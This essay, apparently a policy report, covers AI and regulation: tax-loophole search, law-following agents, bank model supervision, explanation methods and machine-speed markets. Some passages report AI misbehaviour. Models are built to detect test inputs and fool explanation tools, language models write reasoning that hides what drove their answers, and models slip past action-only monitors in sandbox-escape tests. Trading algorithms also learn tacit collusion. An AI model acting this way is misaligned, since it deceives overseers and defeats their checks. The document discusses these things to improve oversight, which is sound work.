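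Legislatures are slow to close loopholes partly because someone benefits from them. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, a May 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, gives the example of carried interest, which lets investment managers pay a lower tax rate on part of their income. Several administrations have tried to end it and failed. Schneier is also confident that big investment banks are already secretly using AI to search tax codes for loopholes, but he gives no evidence.

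Tax agencies can move much faster than legislatures, though. An American law signed on December 22, 2017 capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018, so people rushed to pay their 2018 taxes before the year ended. Schneier on Security's *Hacking the Tax Code* describes how the IRS ruled within days that most of these payments wouldn't qualify. The agency could do this because it only had to interpret the existing law. When Schneier wrote, Congress still hadn't fixed an acknowledged mistake in the same law, one that affected military families.

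### Searching a rule before it takes effect

In answer to his own warning, Schneier argued that regulators can run the same search on a draft rule and close the loopholes before anyone uses them, so AI should favour the defenders in the long run. The danger is greatest in the meantime, while old laws that nobody has searched remain in force.

*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that searches for tax loopholes. The researchers translated parts of several countries' tax and company law into code, and a program tried thousands of ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries. Every complete plan earned the same revenue in the same countries, so under neutral laws each should have left about the same profit after tax, but some left much more. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions central to the well-known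 "Dutch sandwich" scheme, in which companies routed payments through the Netherlands to a tax haven. Comparing after-tax profits is a sensible way to detect a loophole without knowing what it looks like. But the researchers chose which laws to translate with that scheme in mind, so the test was easier than searching an unfamiliar draft law.

Regulators also have to do more checking than firms. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 schemes, of which 300 work, and an expert charges $9,000 to check each one. A firm needs only one working scheme, which it finds after about 3.3 checks on average, for about $30,000. The agency wants to find all 300, so it has to check all 1,000, for $9 million. That is still far less than the more than $3 billion the IRS collected from people who had used Son of BOSS, a single tax shelter from around 2000. But the money would be wasted if legislators left the gaps open.

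Searching in public would also give the results to tax advisers. Blair-Stanek and colleagues publicly released only five of their 36 shelters but gave the IRS all of them. A regulator could likewise keep its list private until the final rule came out, but the public could not then tell whether the regulator had missed a gap or chosen to keep it.

### Whose AI interprets the principle?

If every rule has gaps, legislators could rely more on principles and use AI to make them predictable. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) predicted that the choice between rules and standards would eventually disappear. Legislators would state a goal, and machines would turn it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, which Casey and Niblett call micro-directives. A driver, for example, would see the safe speed for the road and weather at that moment. In Kaplow's terms, the law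 would be as easy to apply as a rule, without anyone having to write out every case beforehand.

This works well for drivers, who mostly want an answer and have little chance to argue, but a bank's lawyers can redesign the deal and ask again. Suppose the regulator's system approves one harmful deal in 1,000 by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, a firm that submits 1,000 versions of a harmful deal has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, and a firm that submits 5,000 has a chance of over 99%. A principle that a fixed model interprets is in effect a very long rule that nobody has read, and firms can search it for gaps.

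If the regulator kept its model secret, firms would use their own AI to predict its output, and honest firms would sometimes guess wrong. When a firm's system classifies a deal as acceptable and the regulator's does not, in the United States a court decides which is right. Since 2024, judges there no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A judge who couldn't follow either system's reasoning would have to interpret the law's aim independently, with fewer published cases to consult if such disputes had moved to arbitration.

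The regulator might do better to answer questions about real deals, charge for each answer and keep a record. A firm that had asked about 5,000 versions of the same deal would find it hard to convince a judge that it had misunderstood the law. The regulator's approval could also lapse if the firm had left out an important fact.

Making principles predictable could reduce compliance with them. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) shows that when a state doesn't enforce a rule, firms can see fairly clearly that it lacks the capacity to do so. When it doesn't enforce a principle, they can't tell whether the state is weak or thinks they have complied, so some go on obeying. AI that predicted enforcement accurately would remove that doubt, and a regulator with too few staff might lose compliance as a result.

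### Agents that obey the law

Developers could also build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their owners want them to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this because capable agents could otherwise commit many of the crimes and other wrongs that people commit with computers. The law would place duties directly on an agent without giving it a person's rights, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls legal actorship without legal personhood. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, specifies that such an agent would interpret laws as lawyers do and treat them as applying to it as they would to a human.

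A law-following agent would have refused to treat Chewco's borrowed money as outside equity. It might well have helped with a version that met the 3% test, because using a gap in a rule is often legal. Obeying the law means obeying its purpose only where the law says so. Britain's general anti-abuse rule for tax, for example, lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of a scheme that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The agent would have to identify such schemes and refuse them. The experiments give little reason to trust models to identify them yet, since the models tended to approve failed tax shelters and missed most of the loopholes in their own plans.

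An agent that went further and refused every plan that defeated a law's purpose would be unpopular with customers. If one adviser's agent saves a company $5 million through a legal loophole and another's declines to, the company will hire the first adviser. Developers would build the second kind of agent only if the law required it. Legislators would also have to decide how far an agent should follow its own view of a law's purpose when lawyers disagree about it. Wide discretion would give the agent's developer some of the power judges have now.

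Even so, the proposal could do a lot to prevent clearly illegal conduct. Enron's finance staff needed colleagues, lawyers and bankers to go along with Chewco. If AI agents do that work and will falsify documents on request, a dishonest manager no longer has to persuade anyone.

### Timing the first way round a rule

Researchers could test Schneier's argument by recording when each new tax rule was published, when a firm first got around it, and when the government closed the gap. They could start with the IRS's public list of abusive shelters, and court cases often reveal when a shelter began. If the typical time before a firm first got around a rule fell from four years to four months after 2024, while closing the gap still took three years, Schneier would be right. If both times fell together, legislators and agencies would be keeping up.

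The most successful schemes stay hidden for years, so recent rules will always look safer than they are. Comparing rules at the same age would help, for example by counting the schemes investigators discovered within three years of each rule's publication. But better detection could raise that count even if firms weren't searching any faster, so researchers would need to know both when each scheme began and when someone noticed it.

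To test whether loopholes can be found in advance, a regulator could use AI to search a draft rule for gaps, seal the list of those it decided not to close, and compare the list five years later with the gaps firms had exploited. This avoids the weakness in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because no model could have read about loopholes that firms hadn't yet used. If the list contained 80% of the exploited gaps, other regulators should copy the method, but if it contained only 10%, they would do better to spend the money on repairing rules faster.

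Principles need a different test. Researchers could ask a regulator's AI system, several firms' systems and a panel of retired judges which of 200 invented deals defeat the law's aim, and measure how often their answers match. The firms' systems would then rewrite the deals the regulator's system rejected until it approved them. If the judges thought most of the rewritten deals now respected the aim, AI would have made the principle both predictable and hard to evade. If the judges still rejected most of them, the firms' systems would only have learned what the regulator's system misses.

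## Whether bank supervisors can check models that no one can explain

American regulators supervise bank models through general principles, and in April 2026 they replaced the old principles with shorter, looser ones. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and what interest to charge, and to estimate how much they could lose in a bad year. Supervisors can't repeat all that work, so they mostly check that a bank tests its own models properly and fixes the bad ones. These practices, which bankers call model risk management, depend on testers who understand the models. That is a problem when a model has learned its method from data and even its developers can't explain its answers.

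### What a bank model does and how it fails

A lending model takes facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, and estimates the chance that the applicant will default. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 to each of 10,000 people. It earns 3%, or $3 million, after costs but before losses from defaults, and it recovers half of what defaulters owe. If 4% default, as the model predicted, the bank loses $2 million on them and makes a profit of $1 million. If 8% default, it loses $4 million on them and has an overall loss of $1 million for the year.

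Bankers usually say a model failed either because it contained an error or because the bank used a sound model for something it didn't suit. This distinction comes from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

JPMorgan made an error of the first kind in January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 came out, when it adopted a new model of how much one of its trading units could lose in a day. The modeller had meant to divide by the average of two numbers, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum, which probably halved the volatility it measured. Reviewers approved the model after limited back-testing, while the trading unit pressed them to hurry. The unit later lost more than $6 billion, though mostly because of the trades themselves. Mortgage lenders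 made the second kind of error before 2007, when they estimated defaults using data from years of rising house prices. Borrowers in trouble during those years could sell the house and repay the loan, so the estimates were reasonable until prices fell.

The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that the people who use a model are less likely to question an answer that suits them. JPMorgan's traders, for example, had no reason to complain about a model that made their positions look safer.

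### Four ways to check a model

SR 11-7 and its 2026 replacement both rely on four checks. One is conceptual soundness, for which a reviewer looks at how the model works and judges whether it makes sense. If a credit model gives people a better score for missing payments, the reviewer can object before the bank lends any money.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model predicts 400 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, and borrowers default independently, the actual number should usually fall between about 360 and 440. A total of 480 would be strong evidence of a fault in the model. But defaults cluster in recessions, so 480 defaults in a recession might be due to the economy rather than a fault in the model.

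How well supervisors can check a model against results depends on what it predicts. If a trading model estimates the loss a bank should exceed on only 1% of days, supervisors can test it on 250 trading days a year, and losses should exceed the estimate on two or three of them. A model of the loss a bank should exceed once in 1,000 years can hardly be tested at all. If the model is right, there is a 90% chance that a century of records contains no such loss. If the true rate is once in 200 years, the chance is still 61%. International capital rules use estimates of roughly this kind to set how much capital large banks need, so supervisors can learn least from results about some of the models that matter most.

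Lending models have a different gap in their record. The bank learns whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a model that wrongly refuses nurses can look excellent for years.

The third check is ongoing monitoring, in which reviewers watch whether the applicants, products and economy still resemble those the model learned from, and whether the model is becoming less accurate. The last is effective challenge, meaning critical review by competent, independent people with the standing to get the model changed. JPMorgan's reviewers were competent, but apparently they had too little time and too little standing to make the traders wait.

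### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which it issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The new guidance keeps the four checks but gives banks much more freedom in how they carry them out.

The most important change for opaque models is that reviewers checking conceptual soundness no longer always have to assess the theory behind a model. For some models, the agencies accept that it may be more practical to use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input affected the answer, or to benchmark the model against others. Without this change, banks would have struggled to justify many machine-learning models, which may predict well without any theory behind them. But interpretability measures have problems, and benchmarking can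 miss a fault that the models share, just as similar asset valuation models can agree on a wrong price.

The agencies also told banks that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if weak model management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. So an examiner who finds that a bank never tested a model now has to show that this was unsafe, which is hard to do without test results.

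Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several more changes. SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. The agencies dropped detailed advice on back-testing and put less weight on keeping the people who validate a model separate from those who build it. They now consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation. This is reasonable in principle, but rigour is much harder for an examiner to check than whether reviewers report to the trading desk, which a staff chart shows. Banks may also use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, provided they take extra care, for example by limiting its use.

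Regulators had good reasons to loosen the old guidance. Orrick notes that examiners had applied it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. A bank with one simple scoring formula gains little from validating it every year, and the OCC has said it never required community banks to do so.

The change is part of a wider shift in supervision. In August 2026 the OCC finalized a rule on unsafe practices and "matters requiring attention", the formal notices that tell a bank to fix something. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* quotes the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, who wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about process and documentation. But when a model is opaque, process and documentation may be all that examiners can check before losses occur. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits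 Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap the new limits on examiners' criticism because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

SR 26-2 covers ordinary machine-learning models but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies called "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to rely on their general risk management for these systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this exclusion for leaving bankers to solve the hardest problems themselves.

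In the OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. Regulators had made a similar request in 2021, the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The new request was still planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The OCC's list of *2026 bulletins* up to December 2 includes a request for comment on banks' outside suppliers, but none on AI or model risk.

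### The "Super Intelligence" framework

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners released on November 4, partly filled this gap. The title comes from Executive Order 14434, published in October, and refers to what officials used to call artificial intelligence, not to AI that is smarter than people. The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

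Its main principle is that a bank's controls could get stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse, however sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners can consider how much harm a mistake would do, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it.

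Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes optional steps for banks that use AI agents. Before using an agent, a bank may write down what it is for, what it must not do, which data it can see and when a person has to step in. The bank may also consider whether it can reverse the agent's actions and explain its decisions. Depending on the system, a person either approves each action beforehand or watches and can intervene. For more consequential systems, the bank may test how it would stop the agent and keep working without it. Morrison Foerster stress that the framework creates no enforceable standards, and most of its advice concerns what banks "may" or "could" do.

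The principle is useful for systems that nobody can explain. If an agent can pay out no more than $100,000 a day and someone checks the account each evening, the bank knows the most it can lose before each check, even if it doesn't understand the agent.

Limiting the damage an AI system can do works less well when the harm is hard to see. An agent that wrongly refuses one loan applicant in 50 costs the bank a little interest each time, so nobody may notice. A cap on payments doesn't help those applicants. It is also hard to rate the consequences of a failure without some idea of how the system could fail. For example, a drafting assistant looks harmless, but it can do harm if a loan committee starts approving whatever its memos recommend.

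State agencies, rather than the OCC, supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the state agencies' umbrella group had published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' decision to keep agentic AI outside their guidance. By contrast, *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured lighter oversight of low-risk uses.

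Bank examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October they were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. They probably do have the tools to ask questions, but it is less clear what they can do about a poor answer.

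### Britain, the EU and Canada

Other regulators have mostly applied their ordinary rules on models to AI. Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied five principles to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The principles cover AI models as well as older ones, require independent validation and make a named senior manager responsible.

Canada's banking supervisor published a guideline in September 2025 that applies to AI models at every bank and insurer it regulates. The guideline takes effect in May 2027 and covers the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

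The EU has gone furthest in law. The European Central Bank expects banks that use machine learning in their capital models to be able to explain those models and to show that better performance justifies the extra complexity. The EU's AI Act classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on documentation, data quality and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027, so the strictest of these regimes on paper may be among the last to affect banks' daily work.

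### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, still require American lenders to tell people why they were refused credit, though regulators may have relaxed their guidance on models. Lenders generally have 30 days to notify an applicant, and must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that having an algorithm too complex to explain doesn't excuse a lender from giving reasons.

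Regulators have withdrawn a lot of guidance since then, including the OCC's 1997 advice on credit scoring, which the April bulletin cancelled. But the act and the regulation still apply. When the CFPB proposed narrowing other parts of Regulation B in late 2025, it didn't propose dropping the duty to give reasons. So although SR 26-2 doesn't cover AI agents that decide on loans, a bank that uses one still has to explain each refusal.

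A lender that uses an old-fashioned scorecard can easily give the reasons for a refusal, because the applicant loses, say, 40 points for missed payments and 25 for high debts. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of factors without giving each a fixed number of points. Many lenders use a method based on the work of the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. The method treats the factors as the members and assigns each a share in the decision to refuse.

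Take a model that refuses people only when their income is low *and* their debt is high. An applicant has both, and the bank compares her with a typical successful applicant, who has neither. Start with the successful applicant and change one factor at a time:

- If income changes first, the model still accepts. Changing the debt then causes the refusal, so debt gets all the blame.
- If debt changes first, the model still accepts. Changing the income then causes the refusal, so income gets all the blame.

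A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of adding the factors, so income and debt each get half of the total effect. With 20 factors there are about a million combinations, so software usually estimates the answer. The bank writes to tell the applicant that her income was too low and her debt too high. Both statements are true, but the bank doesn't tell her that fixing either one would have reversed the refusal.

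A second bank's model might refuse people if their income is low *or* their debt is high. Whichever factor changes first would cause the refusal by itself, so each again gets half the blame, and the two banks would send the same letter. An applicant who then pays off her debts will get a loan from the first bank, but the second will refuse her again because her income is still low.

The shares also depend on whom the bank compares her with. If half of the successful applicants have high debts and good incomes, income accounts for three-quarters of the rejection under the first model and debt for one-quarter, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Regulation B's official commentary also lets a lender choose whether to compare an applicant with everyone who applied or with those who only just passed.

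A counterfactual explanation would be more useful to her. It states what would have changed the decision, such as $6,000 more income or $4,000 less debt. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complicated formula would not explain the decision, but that telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might. But there may be hundreds of counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to mention.

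### Do the explanations match the model?

Explanation methods can also be wrong about a model. Many of them work by inventing variations on an applicant and observing how the model responds. In a 2020 paper, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that based decisions about real people on race or sex, but detected the invented applicants and treated them harmlessly. The explanations often named an irrelevant factor instead of race or sex. LIME, a popular method, was very easy to fool, and a method based on Shapley values was harder to fool but still vulnerable. Few banks would build such a model on purpose, but the weakness affects honest banks too, because the explanation partly describes how the model treats people who don't exist.

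The research group FinRegLab and academics at Stanford ran a test closer to a bank's problem. They took applicants whom lending models had rejected and changed the factors each explanation tool named. If a tool is good, changing the factors it names should lower the model's estimate of risk more than changing random ones. Some tools reliably identified such factors, even for complex models, but others did much worse, and no tool was best on every test. So a bank can probably find a tool that works for its model if it tests the tools on that model.

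Explanations also have to help the people who review models, and the results on this are discouraging. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who saw the model's simple two-factor formula could predict its answers better than people who saw no formula. But they didn't follow the model's good advice any more closely, and they were worse at correcting its big mistake about an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people.

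In another experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Most participants in both studies were members of the public working quickly online. A bank's reviewer has weeks and can run tests, so these results may not apply to reviewers. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with bank examiners.

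### Readable models or good results?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders should stop trying to explain opaque models and use models that people can read. In a 2019 paper she pointed out that an explanation can't match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the model. Where the two differ, the lender gives the borrower a false reason for refusing the loan.

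Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition on explaining opaque models, using data on about 10,000 applications for home equity loans. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, and found that it predicted about as well as the best opaque models they tried. This is good evidence for data of that kind, where each applicant is a row of a few dozen meaningful numbers. But nobody has built a readable model that can do what a language model does with a 90-page loan agreement.

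A readable model can be worth choosing even if it is slightly less accurate. Suppose an opaque model would cut defaults from 4% to 3.8% at the bank with 10,000 loans. That would prevent 20 defaults and save $100,000 a year. Reviewers of a readable model would save $2 million by catching a fault that would have doubled the default rate. The readable model is the better choice if they catch such a fault more than once every 20 years.

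The economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess reach a different conclusion in *Unpacking the Black Box*, which models a regulator who can take in only limited information about a lender's algorithm. In their model, requiring fully readable algorithms is wasteful if the best algorithm is complicated enough and the lender's aims don't differ too much from the regulator's. The regulator does better by allowing the complicated algorithm and checking it only for the particular harm it worries about, such as racial disparities, than by relying on a general explanation of how the algorithm behaves on average. This is a good argument for judging by results, but it depends on the regulator knowing in advance which harm to look for. Before 2007, regulators might not have thought to ask how mortgage models would behave if house prices fell nationwide.

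The choice therefore depends on how soon the results come in. A fraud detector makes thousands of decisions a day, and customers complain quickly about the wrong ones, so a bank can judge it mostly by results. The case for a readable model is stronger for long loans and rare disasters, where results come too late. It is also strong for refusals, which produce no results, although a bank can get some by lending to a few of the people its model would refuse. If it lends $1,000 each to 500 of them, and 20% default and repay only half, the bank loses about $50,000 on those defaults.

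Banks can also combine a language model with a readable formula. The model could extract an applicant's income, debts and employment history from her documents, and the formula could then decide whether to lend. A reviewer could check each extracted fact against the documents, and the reasons for a refusal would come from the formula.

### When AI agents don't show their reasoning

Agents built on language models seem easier to check, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. A bank could keep this text as it would a loan officer's notes, and a second system could scan it for signs of trouble.

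But the written reasoning may not be what produced the decision. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Anthropic found something similar in 2025 when it slipped hints into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

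Those models are old, but newer ones have become harder to check in another way. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute tested models by telling them to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that had access only to their actions. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

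This is a problem for supervisors, who have only just started asking banks how they control their agents. A log of an agent's payments would still be accurate, since it records what happened, but a log of its reasons could become less detailed and less reliable with each new model. A bank that buys its model from an outside company can do little about this. For now, limiting what an agent can do is safer than trusting its explanation of why it acted.

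A bank can at least measure how far to trust the agent's written reasons. It could take 1,000 old loan applications, choose half at random, and add a note to those saying that the applicant knows the branch manager, which should be irrelevant. If the agent approves 70% of applications with the note and 60% of those without, the note is affecting its decisions. If its written reasons almost never mention the note, reviewers shouldn't rely on them.

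### Planting faults for reviewers to find

Rudin's dispute with those who would judge models by their results is testable. Researchers could build 100 lending models, each in a readable and an opaque version, and plant a fault in half of them. One model might use a stand-in for the applicant's sex, and another might go badly wrong if house prices fell. Some faults should leave no trace in past results, because outcomes analysis can't find those. Bank examiners would then review the models, some with the readable versions, others with the opaque versions and explanation tools, and the rest with only the records of predictions and outcomes.

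If examiners with readable models found 40 of the 50 faults and those with explanation tools found 20, regulators would have good reason to require readable models for lending. If both groups found about the same number, without raising more false alarms, the 2026 change on interpretability measures would look sensible. If the examiners who saw only the results did just as well, most of the effort banks put into explanations would be wasted.

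Letters to refused borrowers are even easier to test, because an examiner doesn't have to wait for anyone to reapply. The bank can rerun each refused application with the factors named in the letter changed to the level of a typical successful applicant. If the model accepts 90% of them, the letters give useful reasons. If it accepts 40%, most applicants who follow the letter's advice will be refused again. The examiner should also change the factors one at a time to see whether applicants need to fix only one problem or all of them.

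The effect of leaving AI agents out of the American guidance will be harder to measure. Canada offers a comparison from May 2027, when its guideline takes effect. TD and BMO, two large Canadian banks, also own large banks in the United States, so researchers could compare similar AI systems under the same owner. They would want to know how many faults reviewers caught before an agent went into use, and how many were found only after customers or the bank had lost money. Supervisors keep most of their findings on individual banks confidential, so they would have to agree to publish the totals.

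## Whether central banks can steady markets that run at machine speed

Bank examiners can take weeks to review a lending model, but during a bank run a central bank may have only an afternoon to decide whether to lend, before anyone has had time to value the bank's assets. AI agents that move money faster than people do would shorten that time further.

### Steering expectations and lending in a panic

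A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, but the cost of most borrowing depends on what people expect that rate to be for years ahead. If investors expect it to average 2% over five years, the government will pay roughly 2% to borrow for five years. A statement that persuades them to expect 3% raises that cost at once, before the central bank has changed its rate. Central banks therefore publish their aims, forecasts and reasons in words that people can read.

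A credible promise can even replace action. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, then head of the European Central Bank (ECB), promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Spain's ten-year borrowing rate had been above 7%, and within two months it was below 6%. The ECB set up a bond-buying programme to back the promise but didn't have to buy any bonds under it.

A central bank's other job is to be the lender of last resort. In *Lombard Street* (1873), the journalist Walter Bagehot argued that in a panic a central bank should lend freely, at a high interest rate and against good collateral, to firms that are solvent but short of cash. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $95 million and has made loans that will eventually repay $100 million but would sell for only $80 million today. A central bank loan saves it. If the loans will repay only $94 million, the bank is insolvent, and a central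 bank loan lets the quickest depositors withdraw all their money and leaves the rest with the loss. Honest valuers can differ by six points on a single private loan, so they might disagree about whether this bank should get help.

Collateral reduces the problem, because a central bank that lends $75 million against those loans will probably be repaid either way, but somebody still has to value the collateral and transfer it. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked for another $100 billion the next morning. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost less than $17 billion over ten days. Silicon Valley Bank couldn't get enough collateral to the Federal Reserve in time, and regulators closed it before noon. Its solvency was also doubtful, because its bonds had lost about as much market value as its owners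 had invested.

Those depositors were people using phones. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could move deposits and investments even faster, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted.

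### Twenty-eight minutes in May 2010

Securities markets have already had a crash at machine speed. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share indices were about 4% down on the day when they suddenly fell another 5% or 6%. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* puts the loss at more than $1 trillion within 30 minutes, most of which the market soon recovered. The regulators' investigation produced this timeline:

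- **2:32 p.m.** A fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, had bought some of these contracts and now sold them. The price fell about 3%.
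- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** These traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%.
- **2:45:28.** The exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise.
- **3:00.** Most shares were back near their earlier prices, but in the meantime some had traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

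The selling program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. When the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell. These firms normally hold only a few thousand contracts between them and sell again within minutes, so they couldn't have absorbed 75,000 contracts. High-frequency traders didn't start the crash, but the market had very few buyers willing to hold contracts, even though it looked busy.

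American regulators have since added automatic halts. For most of the day, trades in a large company's shares must stay within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has triggered a 15-minute halt across the whole stock market, which happened four times in March 2020.

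Halts can also make things worse. On August 24, 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds left traders unable to value the funds, because some of the shares inside them weren't trading. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before the market closed, and the authorities dropped the rule within a week. A pause gives buyers time to notice that prices are low, as it did in 2010, but it doesn't provide cash to a firm that has to repay a loan that day.

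### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Algorithms can also distort prices on calm days. Suppose two traders know that a share selling for $100 is worth $110, and every 30 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 100 shares, the price rises to $106.67 and each earns about $333. If each buys only 75, the price rises only to $105 and each earns $375. Either trader could earn more by secretly buying more, so people usually need an agreement to limit their buying.

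Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market whose informed traders were algorithms that learn by trial and error. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they settled into cautious trading and earned more than they would have by competing.

They did so in two ways. When there was little random trading and many other investors ignored information about the asset, the algorithms learned to treat an unusually large price movement as a sign that somebody had traded too much. The others responded by trading aggressively, which punished everyone and so gave each algorithm a reason to hold back.

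With more random trading, an algorithm can't tell whether a rival or chance moved the price. The algorithms still ended up cautious, through what Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. In a simplified version, an aggressive order is equally likely to earn $60 or lose $40, for an average gain of $10, while a cautious order always earns $8. An algorithm tries each once and then repeats whichever has the better average so far. Half the time, the aggressive order loses $40 on its first try, and the algorithm never tries it again. If the first try earns $60, the algorithm keeps placing aggressive orders, but most such algorithms eventually lose often enough to switch to the cautious order too. The error lasts because an algorithm keeps testing only the orders it rates highly, so it doesn't correct estimates that are too low.

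In the share example, the price moves only half the way to the true value instead of two-thirds. An outsider who relies on the price to decide where to invest learns less, which weakens the process Hayek described.

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement. That matters legally, because cartel law usually requires an agreement, but the price is equally uninformative whatever the behaviour is called. A better objection is that the Wharton paper studies simple algorithms in a simulated market. Hadfield and Koh cite real-world evidence, but it comes from German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, not from securities trading. They also cite work suggesting that algorithms behave more competitively if their designers force them to keep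 experimenting. A regulator could test for that, but a firm that profits from its algorithm's caution has no reason to volunteer.

### When agents share a model

Correlated mistakes matter more in a crash than collusion. Suppose 100 funds each have a 5% chance of selling everything on a given day. If they decide independently, about five sell on a typical day, and the chance that 20 or more do is less than one in a million. Now suppose the funds are split about equally among three AI models, and every copy of a model makes the same decision. The average is still five sellers a day, but on about one day in seven, roughly a third of the funds or more sell together.

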